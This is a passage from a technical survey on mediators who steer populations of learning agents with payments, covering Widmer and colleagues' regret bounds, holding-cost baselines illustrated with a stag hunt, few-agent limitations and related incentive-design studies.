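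If the agents have rewards of their own, the mediator has to cancel them, and first it has to learn them. Widmer and colleagues assume that it knows a class of functions that contains the true reward. From the noisy samples, it computes a best estimate $\hat r_t$ and a width $w_t$, the largest disagreement between functions that still fit the data. The payments are

$$u_t=v_\pi-(\hat r_t-w_t)+\big(r_{\max}+\max|v_\pi|\big).$$

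The estimate $\hat r_t-w_t$ is pessimistic because, with high probability, it never exceeds the true reward. The mediator therefore pays extra wherever the reward estimate is uncertain.

If the mediator overestimated the existing rewards for the target's actions, it would add too little reward to them, the agents would avoid them, and it would get no data to correct the mistake. Underestimates on the target's path only make the target more attractive. Underestimates elsewhere can draw agents away from the target, but the mediator then gets the missing data from their visits.

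The theorem includes the total error from this learning as a term $D$, which depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one can still provide new information. For rewards that are linear in a fixed number of parameters, such as the stag hunt's $5p$ and $2+2p$, $D$ grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

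### The rates

Let $L$ be the most the goal can change per unit of distance between distributions. The table gives Widmer and colleagues' bounds on the total gap over $T$ rounds and on the total payment to an average agent. The term $E=36LH^3S\sqrt{AT\ln(THSA/\delta)}$ accounts for learning the transitions. The bounds in the last two rows hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and $1-6\delta$, respectively.

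| Setting | Steering gap | Steering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions, no rewards of their own | $L\sqrt{HSAT\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}$ | $2H\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}$ |
| Unknown transitions, given target policy, no rewards of their own | $L\sqrt{H^3SAT\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}$ | $4H\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}$ |
| Unknown transitions, target found during the run, no rewards of their own | $L\sqrt{H^3SATK\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}+E$ | $4H\sqrt{TK\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)}$ |
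| The same, with unknown rewards of their own | $L\sqrt{H^3SAT(K\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)+D)}+E$ | baseline $+\,4H\sqrt{T(K\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)+D)}+D$ |

If $\mathrm{Ad}(T)$ and $D$ grow as $\sqrt T$, the gap in every row grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average gap per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. The same holds for the cost, apart from the baseline in the last row. If the agents instead play an equilibrium of the modified game in every round, they have no adaptive regret, and the rate for a target found during the run improves to $\sqrt T$.

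The adaptive regret depends on the size of the game. For gradient ascent, Widmer and colleagues' estimate grows as $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, which makes the main term of the gap in the third row of order $H^{11/4}(SA)^{5/4}T^{3/4}$. With two states, two actions and five steps, this bound falls below the largest possible gap only after about a trillion rounds. With ten steps, it takes about 180 times as many rounds. This increase is far smaller than in the bounds for game trees, although those cover a different kind of game.

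Widmer and colleagues also consider a mediator who must learn its own goal from noisy observations, such as a government whose tax revenue depends on profits it does not know. The mediator then has to update its target more often, about $T^{1/6}$ extra times, and the rate worsens from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{5/6}$.

### Cost measured against a holding baseline

If the target is not an equilibrium, the mediator has to keep paying to hold the agents there, as in the earlier section on known learning rules. Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the cost with a baseline that pays $r_{\max}-r$ for every action in every state. With this payment every action earns exactly $r_{\max}$, so no agent gains by leaving the target. The theorem bounds only the excess over this baseline:

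$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\langle u_t(\bar\mu_t)-\big(r_{\max}-r(\bar\mu_t)\big),\,\bar\mu_t\big\rangle\ \le\ 4H\sqrt{T(K\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)+D)}+D .$$

When the pessimistic estimates are correct, the mediator pays at least $r_{\max}-r$ for every action, so the excess is also never negative. The total payment therefore grows in proportion to $T$ whenever the baseline does.

In the population stag hunt, $r_{\max}=5$. Suppose the mediator wants 80% of the population to hunt. Hunting then earns 4 and gathering earns 3.6. The baseline raises both to 5 by adding 1 for hunters and 1.4 for gatherers, an average of 1.08 per round. The mediator could hold the population there by adding 0.4 for gatherers only, an average of 0.08. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

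| Target share of hunters | Hunting earns | Gathering earns | Baseline, average payment | Cheapest holding payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, where everyone gathers, the baseline adds 3 to each agent's reward per round, or 3 million over a million rounds, to hold an equilibrium that needs no added reward. The total is this large because the baseline raises the reward for every action to the highest possible anywhere in the game, instead of the highest available at the target.

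Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other choices may cost less and leave them to future work. Their proof seems to allow one saving, because the bound on the gap does not depend on the constant added to all payments. The mediator could therefore add only enough to keep every payment non-negative. In one-step games, the holding payment would then approach the cheapest one as the reward estimates improve. With several states, the mediator could still overpay, because a well-paid action in a state that nobody visits can determine the constant.

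*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, an oracle that knows the agents' preferences, and proves that the principal's total regret against it grows more slowly than time. But it assumes that the agents play an equilibrium in response to each incentive and that the principal can tax them as well as pay them.

### Few agents, and crowds that change the transitions

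The number of agents does not appear in any of these bounds, but the definition of regret assumes that there are many, because it holds the population's distribution fixed when one agent changes its policy. With few agents, one agent's change of policy also changes the payments.

Suppose everyone should play A in the one-step game, and the payment for A is $2x$, where $x$ is the share of agents playing B. If one of two agents plays B, then $x=1/2$ and the payment for A is 1. By the definition, the agent on B loses 1 per round. But if it switched to A, $x$ and the payment would both fall to zero, so it would gain nothing. The other agent can keep collecting 1 per round forever. In a population of a million, the same effect leaves at most one agent on B when no agent can gain by switching.

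The target also describes the population as a whole. If the target is to play A half the time, the population meets it when half the agents always play A and the rest always play B. Payments alone are therefore enough for mixed targets here, even though Zhang and colleagues prove that payments cannot always make two agents each choose between two actions with equal probability.

Few-agent Markov games also differ in that one agent's actions can change another's transitions. The same can happen in large populations when the crowd affects the transitions, as when traffic determines how far a driver gets. A fixed policy then no longer produces a fixed distribution, so the regret comparison no longer holds. Small differences in the crowd can also grow. If a unit of difference can shift the next step's distribution by up to $c$, differences can multiply by $1+c$ at every step. For $c=1$, that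 is a factor of about 1,000 over ten steps. Widmer and colleagues leave this case open.

### Experiments and later work

Widmer and colleagues report no experiments, and there seem to be no later tests of their algorithm. The closest work with experiments is *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025). They allow the crowd to affect the transitions, but their designer knows the model and chooses one fixed set of rules, and the agents then play an equilibrium. They prove that if the rewards and transitions change smoothly with the crowd, a solution for an infinite population is also good for $N$ agents, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. They prove the same rate separately for auctions, where a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins, but the constant can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

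The algorithm simulates several hundred steps of mirror descent and calculates how a small change in the rules would alter the result. In one test, people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the designer sets a price for each spot to reduce crowding. In auctions, the optimised rules raised more revenue than the usual format in which the highest bidders win and pay their bids. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the prediction for an infinite population.

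These results support using a crowd model for moderately large groups. They do not test steering, because the designer does not adapt its rules to agents as they learn, and the experiments do not measure a steering cost. The beach game would be a natural test for Widmer and colleagues' algorithm, since the crowd there affects only the rewards. However, the reward for an empty spot has no upper limit, so the experimenter would first have to cap it.
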